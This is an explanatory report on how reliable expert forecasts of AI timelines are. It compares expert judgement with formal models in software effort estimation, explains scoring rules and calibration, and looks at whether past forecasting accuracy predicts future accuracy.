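# How reliable are expert forecasts of AI capability timelines, and what can track records tell us?

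## What does it mean for a forecast of AI progress to be reliable?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as a given score on a test or the ability to do office work as well as a professional. Governments use timelines to judge how soon they need new rules, and companies and safety researchers use them to plan their work. The fullest timelines are probability distributions, which might give, for example, a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. People usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached.

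Credible forecasters' median dates for advanced AI are decades apart. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI specialists in April and May of that year. The median specialist expected AI to outperform nine in ten professionals at most desk work in 2050, assuming this happens this century. Six months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small group that writes forecasts and scenarios, gave a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A ministry that could plan over decades if it trusted the specialists would have only about a year if it trusted the AI Futures Project.

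Some of this gap comes from quoting medians, which can be far apart even when two forecasters' distributions overlap a good deal. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) recorded a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, whose median for full automation is 2040. Patel also compared their probabilities for a single event, an "intelligence explosion" that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo's was above 50% and Erdil's was around 20%, and both agreed that the difference was not huge.

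Different definitions explain more of the disagreement. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that much disagreement remains even when definitions and information are the same. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, forecast very different dates. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) estimated that disagreement between experts made up about half of all the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. So a planner has to choose which experts to believe, or how much weight to give each, and can base that choice on the method behind a forecast and the forecaster's results so far.

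### Timelines and project estimates

The closest everyday relative of an AI timeline is an estimate of how long a project will take. In both cases someone judges how much work is left and how fast it is getting done:

time remaining = work remaining ÷ rate of work

When progress compounds, it is easier to count in doublings. If a measured ability stands at h, the milestone requires H, and the ability doubles every d months, then

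time remaining = d × log₂(H ÷ h)

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It measures progress towards the milestone by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation organisation METR publishes time horizons for software tasks. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon required, at 80% success, from three years to one, and his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

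A back-of-envelope sum shows how much hangs on those two numbers. The best models stood at about 1.5 hours in April 2026. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the older figures imply about 12 doublings and a wait of 66 months; the newer ones imply a little over 10 doublings and 42 months. Two revised inputs take two years off the wait. (Kokotajlo's actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The full model also lets the pace of progress change as AI takes over research, which this sum ignores.)

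Forecasting AI progress differs from forecasting a software project partly because a software client writes a specification, and nobody has written one for human-level AI. Even the narrower Automated Coder milestone has no clear threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that they did not know what time horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does.

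An AI forecaster mostly estimates the work of several competing companies, some of it secret, whereas a project manager estimates the work of a single team nearby. Sarma and colleagues counted four leading laboratories that released major new models within 25 days in late 2025.

The third difference is that AI forecasters also have to forecast the rate of work, which a project manager can often read off last month's timesheets. Funding may rise or fall. AI research has been through "winters" before, and Sarma and colleagues think that tight credit, a technical plateau or a public backlash could cause another. AI also speeds up the work of building AI. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR assessment of the AI company Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their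 model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by that date at under 4%.

### Who makes the forecasts, and how

Domain experts on AI are usually researchers who publish in the field. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and they may know little about AI. Company leaders are domain experts who see systems before release and also benefit from excitement about them. A panel is a fixed group that answers questions repeatedly, which shows how its members' views change. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began with 339 experts and also questions superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus instead pool the answers of anyone who wants to take part.

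Each group has a weakness. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that doing AI research is a different skill from predicting its course, and that skill at forecasting near-term political questions may not carry over to radically new events. The groups also overlap. For example, Eli Lifland helped lead Samotsvety, a team of very successful superforecasters, and now co-writes the AI Futures Project's formal models.

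The line between a formal model and a judgement needs some care, because almost every forecast contains both. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, drew it at the last step, the one that turns an understanding of the task into a number. If that step is intuitive, the estimate is judgement-based, however much analysis came before. If it is mechanical, so that the same inputs always give the same answer, the estimate comes from a formal model. A typical formal model in software engineering has the form

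effort = a × sizeᵇ × adjustment factor

where analysts often fit a and b to past projects, and the adjustment reflects such things as the team's skill and the complexity of the work. Yet someone usually has to guess the size before the work begins, so the model can inherit that person's optimism. Kokotajlo's required time horizon plays the same part in an AI model: the arithmetic is mechanical and the input is an opinion. Researchers have long compared the two kinds of estimate on real software projects, and formulas win less often than one might expect.

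### Accuracy, bias and calibration

For estimates of quantities, such as hours of work, accuracy means closeness to the actual figure. The usual measure is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For n estimates,

MAPE = (100% ÷ n) × Σ |actual − estimate| ÷ actual

Under mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), a job estimated at 100 hours that takes 140 has an error of 40 ÷ 140, or about 29%. MAPE ignores the direction of errors, so it can't show bias, which is a tendency to err mostly one way. Jørgensen cites evidence that software projects use on average 30–40% more effort than estimated. MAPE also penalizes low estimates less, because an estimate that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while the error of one that is too high has no limit.

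The percentage error of a forecast date should be measured against the actual wait, not the calendar year. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 predicts that a milestone will arrive in 2035, and it arrives in 2030. The forecast wait was ten years and the actual wait was five, so the error is 100%. Dividing the five-year miss by 2030 would give an error of a quarter of one percent, which is absurd. The error can't be calculated until the milestone arrives, so forecasts of late dates go unscored for longer than forecasts of early ones.

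Forecasts that include probabilities can also be tested for calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Software estimators are poorly calibrated. Jørgensen reports that the ranges in which they were 90% confident contained the true effort only 60–70% of the time.

A reliable forecast needs more than good calibration. Suppose 20 out of 100 questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who answers 20% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell a planner which events to prepare for. A second forecaster gives 70% to 20 of the questions, 14 of which turn out "yes", and 7.5% to the other 80, 6 of which do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, but far more useful because the forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

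### Scoring a probability

The Brier score rewards both qualities. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, and over many questions one takes the average. In the example above, the forecaster who always answers 20% averages 0.16 and the more discriminating one about 0.10. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened:

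logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Written this way, a lower score is again better. The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite logarithmic score. Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes the chance is q but states p should expect a Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

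One forecaster might give an AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving by a set date, while another gives it 25%.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

If the milestone arrives, the forecaster who said 25% scores better on both rules, but a planner can conclude little from this one result. Both forecasters thought the event unlikely. If 10% was the right probability, the event would still happen one time in ten, and the worse forecaster would then score better. Someone who said 90% on a whim would have beaten them both, with a Brier score of 0.01.

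Suppose the planner began with no view about which forecaster had the better-founded number. The one who said 25% gave the event 2.5 times the probability that the other did, so its occurrence moves the odds from even to 5 to 2 in that forecaster's favour, a probability of about 71%. That is some evidence, but few people would base a national policy on it. If 25% really is the right figure each time, the planner needs about 32 questions of this sort, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1. This calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which AI questions often are not, because one unexpected advance can settle several of them at once.

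### Who decides whether it happened

Scoring a forecast requires knowing whether it came true, and for AI people often disagree about that. Forecasters therefore try to set resolution rules in advance that specify what counts, who decides, and by when. Metaculus, for example, uses four concrete conditions for artificial general intelligence (AGI). 80,000 Hours finds these too strict, since they include general robotic abilities, and also too lax, since a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues add that conditions narrow enough to check are easier to meet than the broad idea behind them, which probably makes the forecast dates on such platforms earlier.

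The Forecasting Research Institute instead let its panel decide whether AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It then asked how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on that agreement, so it implies a 50% chance by 2050 only if the panel does agree before 2100. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts put three-quarters of their conditional probability before 2065, which gives about 60% by then. Without the condition, their median would fall between 2050 and 2065.

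A forecast of how a panel will vote can be mistaken for the probability of an outcome. An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, objected that the two are different. A respondent might feel sure that progress will fall near a boundary between scenarios and that the panel will split 60 to 40 in favour of "slow". That respondent would correctly answer 60%, but would put the probability that "slow" wins the vote close to 100%. The institute revised its report, as a comment beneath its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges.

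### Benchmarks, effects and thresholds

Forecasts of AI progress have at least three different targets. Some forecasts are of scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests, and these can be checked soon and with little ambiguity. Others are of effects in the world, such as revenue, the share of work done with AI, or economic growth. Still others are of broad thresholds, such as human-level AI, which concern general ability and can't be captured by a single test.

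The same forecasters can be much more accurate on some targets than on others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a set of LEAP forecasts against events. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd's own forecast was higher than most, at 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasts of AI's effects were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual 5.7%, and most correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Averaging the mathematics and GDP questions into one score would hide this difference in accuracy, which is what a planner most needs to know.

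The effects of AI lag behind its abilities. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories gained productivity from electrification two to four decades after they began to adopt it, but warn that software spreads much faster. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

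A broad threshold such as AGI can be just as far from what benchmarks measure. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. For AGI, the same two groups said 2050 and 2047. Most of them evidently think AGI requires much more than success at those tasks. They may be wrong, and a good record on the eight-hour question would not show whether they are, because a forecaster can correctly predict progress on a benchmark while badly misjudging how much it leaves out.

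## Do experienced estimators beat formal models at predicting project effort?

Software projects are good for comparing expert judgement with formal models because companies estimate many of them and later learn how much work each one took. The fullest comparison is still Jørgensen's 2007 review of sixteen studies. Experts were more accurate on average in ten of the studies, and models in six. This supports the weaker claim that the average expert did about as well as the average model, not that experience beats models, and neither did very well.

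### The sixteen studies

Jørgensen started from a near-complete list of journal papers on software effort estimation and added conference papers from a library database. Seventeen papers compared experts with models, but one gave too little information about its estimates to be usable. Jørgensen sent summaries of the other sixteen to their authors, who replied about thirteen of them with only minor corrections.

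An "expert" in the review is anyone competent to estimate software work. Most of the experts were professionals, but two studies used students. The "models" range from commercial tools with many inputs to the simple rule that this year's student project will take as much effort as last year's.

Most of the models are versions of the formula introduced earlier, effort = a × sizeᵇ × adjustment factor. Suppose a company measures size in thousands of lines of code and effort in person-months, and its past projects give a = 3 and b = 1.1. It now plans a program of 50,000 lines, with an adjustment of 1.2 because the team is new to its tools:

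effort = 3 × 50¹·¹ × 1.2 ≈ 266 person-months

The formula does not correct errors in its inputs. If someone had guessed 40,000 lines instead, it would have given 208 person-months, 22% less. If the value of a came from another company's projects and the right value here was 2, the true figure would be 177 and the original estimate would be 50% too high.

Eight of the studies show how widely the results vary. The errors are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE), rounded.

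| Study | Experts' error | Models' errors | More accurate on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, laboratory: 5 professionals, 10 projects | 32% to 1,107% | 107%, 758% | Experts |
| 1992, laboratory: 1 professional, 5 projects | 31% | 53%, 103%, 619% | Expert |
| 1997, one company: 26 projects | 20% | 10% | Model |
| 1997, one company: 140 maintenance projects | 57% | 40%, 71% | Experts |
| 1998, field: 7 student teams | 16% | 19% | Experts |
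| 1999, laboratory: 68 professionals, 48 projects | 243% | 127%, 154% | Models |
| 2002, one company: 145 maintenance projects | 25% | 44% | Experts |
| 2007, field: 18 projects | 18% | 7% | Model |

### How close the contest was

Ten to six is a narrow result, since 16 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. The errors were also similar in size. Twelve studies reported mean absolute percentage error, and when Jørgensen weighted them by their number of observations, the experts' error was 99% and the models' was 107%. Without the 1991 laboratory study, both figures fell to 78%. The six field studies have the most observations and are probably the most useful to a manager of real projects. Experts were more accurate in three of them and models in the other three, with no large differences.

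Some of the wins are also less impressive than they sound. In a 1990 study, fourteen project leaders estimated a project that had in fact taken 8 person-months. Their average estimate was 28.4, while two commercial tools gave 27.7 and 48.5. The review scores this for the experts because it averages over the models. It scores the 140 maintenance projects for the experts for the same reason, although one of the two models there had a much lower error than the staff. (That model had unfair help: the researchers kept only its best version, and it could learn from projects that finished later.)

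At least one of the models' wins is doubtful as well. In the company with 26 projects, a specialist team used the model and had an error of 10%. The same method had an error of 58% when applied exactly as the textbooks prescribe. The team's judgement presumably made much of the difference.

A manager's choice of expert or model can matter more than the choice between the two methods. The best model beat the average expert in seven of the eight studies that allow the comparison. Only two studies compare the best expert with the best model, and the expert won both times. In the same two studies the worst expert did worse than the worst model. A manager who can pick out the best estimator should therefore listen to that person, and one who can't may be safer with a good model. (Past accuracy is some guide to who the best estimators are, as the next section discusses.)

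Few of the studies tested the effect of experience. The 1999 study of 68 professionals did, and found an average error of 94% for the senior group and 321% for the junior group. The seniors were more accurate than one of the two models but less accurate than the other, a simple regression.

Jørgensen's summaries of the evidence differ. Jørgensen and Gruschke wrote that unaided expert estimates seem, on average, "just as accurate" as those from sophisticated models. Jørgensen's later InfoQ article, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, says that models seem less accurate on average. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016), which defends the well-known COCOMO model, cites Jørgensen for the view that there is no clear case for experts. The numbers best fit the "just as accurate" summary.

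### Models built for somewhere else

Models do better than experts in many other fields, and Jørgensen offers two explanations for why they don't in estimating project effort. The first is that companies often use models without calibrating them to data from their own past projects.

The review's table on calibration gives this some support. Models with little calibration did worse than the average expert in four studies, better in one and had mixed results in one. Models built only from local or very similar projects did better in four, worse in two and had mixed results in three. However, the table doesn't quite match the study descriptions in the review's appendix, which have the local models doing better in three, worse in three and having mixed results in two. Calibration seems to make models about as good as the average expert, but not clearly better.

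The three studies that tested both kinds of model on the same projects give better evidence, because the difficulty of the work was the same for both. The locally built models were more accurate in every study. In the 1992 study, for example, a model built from one expert's own reasoning had an error of 53%, while two general models had errors of 103% and 619%. The expert was more accurate than all three models, with an error of 31%.

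In one clear exception, an uncalibrated model had an error of 23% on ten projects, while the experts had an error of 34%. Jørgensen suggests that the model was calibrated by accident, because it was built from projects much like the ones it was tested on.

Shepperd (2025), in *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, looks back on a method, first published in 1997, that estimates a new project from the most similar finished ones. Shepperd recalls that general cost models did very poorly outside the field they came from. The 1997 tests suggested that the method's accuracy began to stabilize once a company had about ten past projects to draw on. A formal model of AI timelines has no comparable set of past arrivals of human-level AI to fit, so it has to use other data, such as benchmark trends.

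### What only the experts knew

The second explanation is that experts have information the model doesn't. They have met the client, and they may know that one of the programmers has already done a very similar job.

If this were the main reason for the experts' success, they should lose their advantage when the models have the same information. But experts won three of the four studies where both had the same information, and when the experts knew more, they won seven studies and lost five. This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, but four studies can't settle much. Two of the three wins are also not fully independent, because the 1992 study used the most accurate expert from the 1991 study and both tested the same two general models. The third win came from a study of 25 students who estimated two projects each, and the one loss came from a study of 68 professionals.

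Jørgensen puts more weight on a comparison of error sizes. The experts' average error was 157% in the studies that gave them no extra information and 36% in the studies that did. The 157% includes one person in the 1991 study, with a background in military software, whose average error was 1,107%. Without that person, it would be about 106%.

A bigger problem is that the models' errors differ between the two groups of studies, even though the models never had the extra information. Their average error in the appendix is about 226% in the first group and about 31% in the second. Even without COCOMO, which did extremely badly, the first figure is about 100%. The projects in the first group must have been harder for everyone to estimate, or the data worse. Inside knowledge probably does help experts, but this comparison can't show how much.

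People inside AI companies see unreleased systems, but the software studies give only weak grounds for assuming that this makes their AI timelines more accurate.

### The opposite result in psychology and medicine

The software results look odd beside a much larger body of research on predictions about people, such as diagnoses. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies and found that statistical formulas usually outperformed clinicians. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal … and Formal … Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that it was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to a passage in *Notes on Meehl 1954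 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5% of studies.

The usual explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs and weights each factor by how well it has predicted in the past. People are inconsistent and often give weight to things that don't matter.

Jørgensen gives two reasons why this may not carry over to software. One is that formulas depend on stable relationships. Human biology changes slowly, while programming tools and methods change every few years, which alters how much work a program of a given size takes. Research on business forecasting has similarly found that judgement does better in unstable periods and models do better in stable ones.

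The other reason is that a fair test gives both sides the same data, and in software the experts normally have more than the models do. Psychologists call this kind of extra information "broken leg" cues, after the example of a formula that predicts someone's weekly trip to the cinema without accounting for the fact that the person has just broken a leg. To make the test fair, a researcher would have to hide from the experts much of what they use in real work.

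The first reason seems stronger, given how little evidence the review's own studies provide about inside knowledge. It also applies beyond software. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes world politics as unfriendly to algorithms because the data are hard to quantify and reference classes (sets of similar past cases) are hard to find. AI timelines have both problems. But instability is bad for experts too, since their experience also goes out of date.

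Formulas don't always beat clinicians either. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) tested how well therapists and a machine-learning model could predict which patients would stop harming themselves. The model was right 67% of the time and the therapists 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Jørgensen against Boehm

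In *Software Development Effort Estimation* (2009), Jørgensen debated this question with Barry Boehm, who had led the development of COCOMO. They deliberately took opposite sides, although both liked to combine expert judgment with formal models.

Jørgensen argued that there was probably more to gain from improving judgement than from improving formal models, since only 15% of the journal papers on effort estimation had analysed judgement. After more than 40 years and over a thousand studies and reports, few companies used formal models much, and some that officially did were presenting judgements as model estimates. Jørgensen also knew of no model that could mechanically account for factors such as a serious conflict between the project leader and the best programmer.

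Boehm replied that ten studies out of sixteen was not conclusive, and that estimates made for a study may be unlike those made at the start of a real project. If most companies relied on experts, the results were not encouraging, since only four of the 50 completed projects in one analysis had come within 10% of their estimates. Boehm also thought that some tests of COCOMO had been unfair because they used only its basic version. The basic version came within a factor of 1.3 of the true effort on 29% of the 63 projects in its database, while a version with 15 more inputs did so on 78%. This difference may overstate the larger version's advantage, because a model with more inputs will usually fit its own database better whether or not it predicts new projects better. Jørgensen answered that simple models typically predict as well as advanced ones.

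Boehm's best argument for formal models was that an expert can quietly lower an estimate to please a client, whereas someone who wants a lower number from a model has to change one of its inputs, and others can see that change. Jørgensen objected that the inputs are themselves judgements and can be swayed by the same pressure to please a client. That is true, but a visible change is easier to challenge than a private one. Published models of AI timelines have the same advantage. When Kokotajlo cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder, readers could see the change and disagree with it.

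Boehm also reported a survey of 44 acquisition managers and cost estimators. They valued models most for preparing and evaluating cost proposals, and judgement most for decisions such as whether to build software or buy it. The respondents were people at specialist events on cost estimation, and their opinions are weak evidence about accuracy.

Jørgensen and Boehm disagreed mainly about how to improve estimates. Jørgensen wanted to focus on judgement, while Boehm wanted to focus on keeping old estimates, comparing them with results and correcting both the experts and the models. Boehm had once thought this would make estimates steadily better, but had come to believe that the software field changes too fast for that.

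### Combining experts and models

If experts and models make different mistakes, averaging their estimates should cancel out some of the errors. Four of the sixteen studies tested combinations, and Jørgensen found that the combined estimates were about as accurate as the best single method.

The largest gain came in the study of 68 professionals. Working alone, they had an average error of 243%. When they could see a model's estimate before giving their own, their error fell to 126% with one model and 136% with the other. The models alone had errors of 154% and 127%, so the professionals improved on only the first model. Yet on average they believed the combination had not helped.

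Averaging human estimates with formal models can make them less accurate. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) used four public sets of project records, one of which includes a human estimate for each project. In that set, the human estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.27, and averaging them equally with three models raised this to about 1.58. The models' errors were very similar, so the average in effect gave three-quarters of the weight to a single, less accurate estimate. A method that set the weights by earlier accuracy gave the human estimate about 90% of the weight and barely increased the error.

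In the other three sets, which contain only model estimates, combining the estimates cut the average error by 1–9%, too little to rule out chance. The set with human estimates was also used in the 2002 study in the table above, so the new result is not independent evidence for the experts. The company often used two or three estimation methods per project, so some of its "human" estimates may already have been combinations.

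Another approach is to use machine learning to correct the experts' estimates. Sarro, Moussa and colleagues (2021), in *Learning From Mistakes*, trained models on the past errors of human estimators in 402 industrial projects. In 31 of 36 cases, the corrected estimates were significantly better than random guesses, the experts' own estimates and ordinary machine learning. This method needs a long record of the same kind of estimate, which AI forecasters don't yet have for distant milestones.

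### Overruns and overconfidence

Software projects usually overrun, and estimators are overconfident. The true effort falls outside their 90% ranges in three or four projects out of ten, when it should do so in only one. The later InfoQ article reports an average overrun of about 30% and little improvement since the 1980s.

Part of the overrun comes from how clients choose suppliers. Suppose five companies bid for a job, and their estimates are right on average but typically miss by 20% either way. The lowest of the five bids will on average be about 23% too low. If the client always picks the lowest, projects will overrun by about 30% even though no company is biased. Consistent with this, the article reports that underestimation is common in competitive bidding, while in-house projects show no such tendency.

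Estimators are also easy to mislead. If they learn the client's budget first, their estimates shift towards it, usually without their noticing. Researchers have found no reliable way to undo this effect. AI forecasters who read one another's predicted dates before giving their own may be influenced in a similar way.

To correct ranges that are too narrow, the article recommends basing them on past errors instead of intuition. For example, if nine in ten of a company's past projects took between 0.9 and 1.9 times their estimates, the range for a job estimated at 1,000 hours should be 900 to 1,900 hours.

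Formal models may help most against the worst overruns. In the company with 26 projects, every error above 30% came from expert judgement. In a survey of 597 Dutch companies, 9.5% of very large projects at companies that relied more on experts took more than twice the estimated effort. None of the 21 very large projects at companies that used models did. But the companies that relied more on experts had more projects with overruns below 10%. Jørgensen calls this evidence weak. If the pattern is real, the better method depends on whether a planner cares more about typical errors or rare, large ones.

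### Hours of work and dates on a calendar

All these studies are about effort, meaning hours of work, whereas AI timelines are about calendar time. A job of 1,200 hours takes four people ten weeks if each works 30 hours a week, and takes two people twenty. If the team also has to wait six weeks for a client's approval, a date based only on hours of work will be wrong even if the effort estimate is perfect. Someone good at estimating effort could therefore be poor at estimating dates, especially when staff, funding or computing power may change along the way.

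People can also make an effort estimate come true. A team with a budget of 100 hours may drop features to stay within it, or polish its work until the hours are used up. In five of the sixteen studies, the experts' estimates came from real projects and could influence the work, while researchers calculated the models' estimates separately. The experts were more accurate in three of those five, but Jørgensen lists this influence among the review's limits because it could have made them look better than they were. An outside forecaster can't influence AI progress in this way, although the head of an AI company has some power to make a forecast come true.

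Other limits could have biased the results against the experts. In the study of 18 projects, people tended to use the model on easier work. The model's error was 7% and the experts' was 18%, but experts with some experience of similar projects had an error of only 10%. None of the other field studies checked for this. Most of the studies also report little about how the experts reached their estimates, so a quick guess and a careful group process both count as "expert judgement". Some researchers may never have published tests in which their own models did worse than the experts.

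### Machine learning and language models

Newer methods haven't clearly changed the result. Sarro, Petrozziello and Harman wrote in 2016 slides that earlier automated methods still could not match human estimates after about 30 years of research. Alhamed and Storer (2022), in *Evaluation of Context-Aware Language Models and Experts for Effort Estimation*, tested models that read the text of a task and sorted the task into one of several time bands, from an hour to more than two weeks. On nine open-source projects, the experts were slightly more accurate than the best model, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. Measured in hours, the experts' average error was still around 280%.

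Current language models can estimate effort without special training. Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, gave four of them tasks from 16 projects and asked for "story points", the rough units in which many teams estimate work. The models' answers matched the teams' estimates better than a neural network's did, even though the network had been trained on 80% of each project's data. But the study used the developers' own estimates as the correct answers, so it shows that language models can imitate human estimates, not whether the models or the developers came close to the work actually needed.

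AI models are worse at estimating their own speed. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), leading models' estimates were typically four to six times the actual duration, apparently because they gave durations suited to a person. More recent agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks, give different estimates for themselves and for people. In *AgentTime* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 typically estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would. In one extreme case it forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person. Formulas fitted to human labour and managers' experience of how long people take are of little use for estimating work that an agent will do.

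Experienced people can misjudge such a change even in their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR asked developers to forecast how long tasks would take them with and without AI tools. They expected the tools to save time, but three-quarters of them were slower with AI. Their forecasts were still somewhat informative, because the slowdown was smaller on the tasks where they had expected AI to help most.

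## Does past accuracy show who will be accurate next?

The software studies showed that a manager gains a good deal from knowing who the best estimators are. Past accuracy helps identify them, though a short record is weak evidence. The evidence is strongest for short-range questions about world politics, where researchers have scored hundreds of people on many questions and found that the same people kept doing well. Nobody has shown the same for forecasts that run for decades.

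### Twenty programmers and five tasks

For *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke (2007) hired twenty experienced software professionals to do the same five programming tasks. Each person estimated how long a task would take, completed it, and only then saw the next one. The whole job took about 30 to 60 hours. For every pair of people, the researchers predicted that whoever had been more optimistic on the first three tasks would also be more optimistic on the last two. They were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

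In Jørgensen's review of the same year, the correlation between earlier and later accuracy was 0.40. A correlation of 0 would mean that earlier results were no help in predicting later ones, and 1 would mean that they predicted them perfectly. At 0.40, someone whose past accuracy was one standard deviation better than average should, on average, be 0.4 standard deviations better in future. Suppose the average error is 30% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. A person with a past error of 20% should then expect an error of about 26% next time. The expected error is higher because part of the good record was luck, which does not carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects anyone picked for an outstanding record.

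The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.05 to 0.72, because the study had only twenty people. The correlation and the success rate in picking from pairs also don't quite match. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.40 should give about 63% success, and 68% success would need a correlation of about 0.54. One reason may be that the 68% concerns optimism rather than accuracy, and someone who always estimates far too high is inaccurate but not optimistic. Jørgensen and colleagues also warn that single extreme results could distort correlations in their data. However, the twenty had similar skills and backgrounds, and past results would probably separate people better in a more varied group.

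Nothing else they tested on the twenty predicted optimism as well. Programming speed, memory for past effort and people's own opinion of how optimistic they were each predicted correctly in 56% of pairs, and a psychological test of optimism did so in 53%. Confidence predicted correctly in 61%, but the more confident people were usually the more optimistic ones, which is awkward for anyone who trusts confident experts. Most of the twenty thought it at least 60% likely that the work would take within 10% of their estimate, but that happened 15% of the time.

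### How much a longer record helps

The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test should be, gives the benefit of a longer record. If two records of the same length have a correlation of r, two records that are each k times as long should have a correlation of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Starting from 0.40, records twice as long give 0.80 ÷ 1.40, or 0.57. Records four times as long give 1.60 ÷ 2.20, or 0.73.

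The formula assumes that every part of the record measures the same skill equally well, that the skill doesn't change, and that luck on one task is independent of luck on the next. The programming study departs slightly from these assumptions because one of its two records covered three tasks and the other covered two, and because people who overran on one task seemed to become more pessimistic on the next. AI forecasts depart much further from the last assumption because their outcomes are often linked.

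The formula also lengthens both the past and the future record. A planner can collect more past results but may care about only a few future ones. If only the past record grows, the correlation rises less, to the square root of the product of r and the Spearman-Brown figure.

| Length of past record | Future record equally long | Future record of original length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.40 |
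| Twice as long | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Four times as long | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Even someone who knew each person's skill exactly could not get past 0.63, since luck would still affect the handful of future tasks.

### The Good Judgment Project

Much longer records exist for world politics. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments for five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, run by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test or a downgrade of Greek government debt, and could revise them until the question closed. IARPA chose the questions, so the team could not pick ones that suited its methods. The project calculated Brier scores by adding the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its scores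 range from 0 to 2, twice the range of the scale introduced earlier.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 volunteers through the first two years in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. On average, the volunteers answered 121 of the 199 questions and had a Brier score of 0.30, against 0.53 for someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Because people could choose easy questions, the researchers compared each person with others who had answered the same questions.

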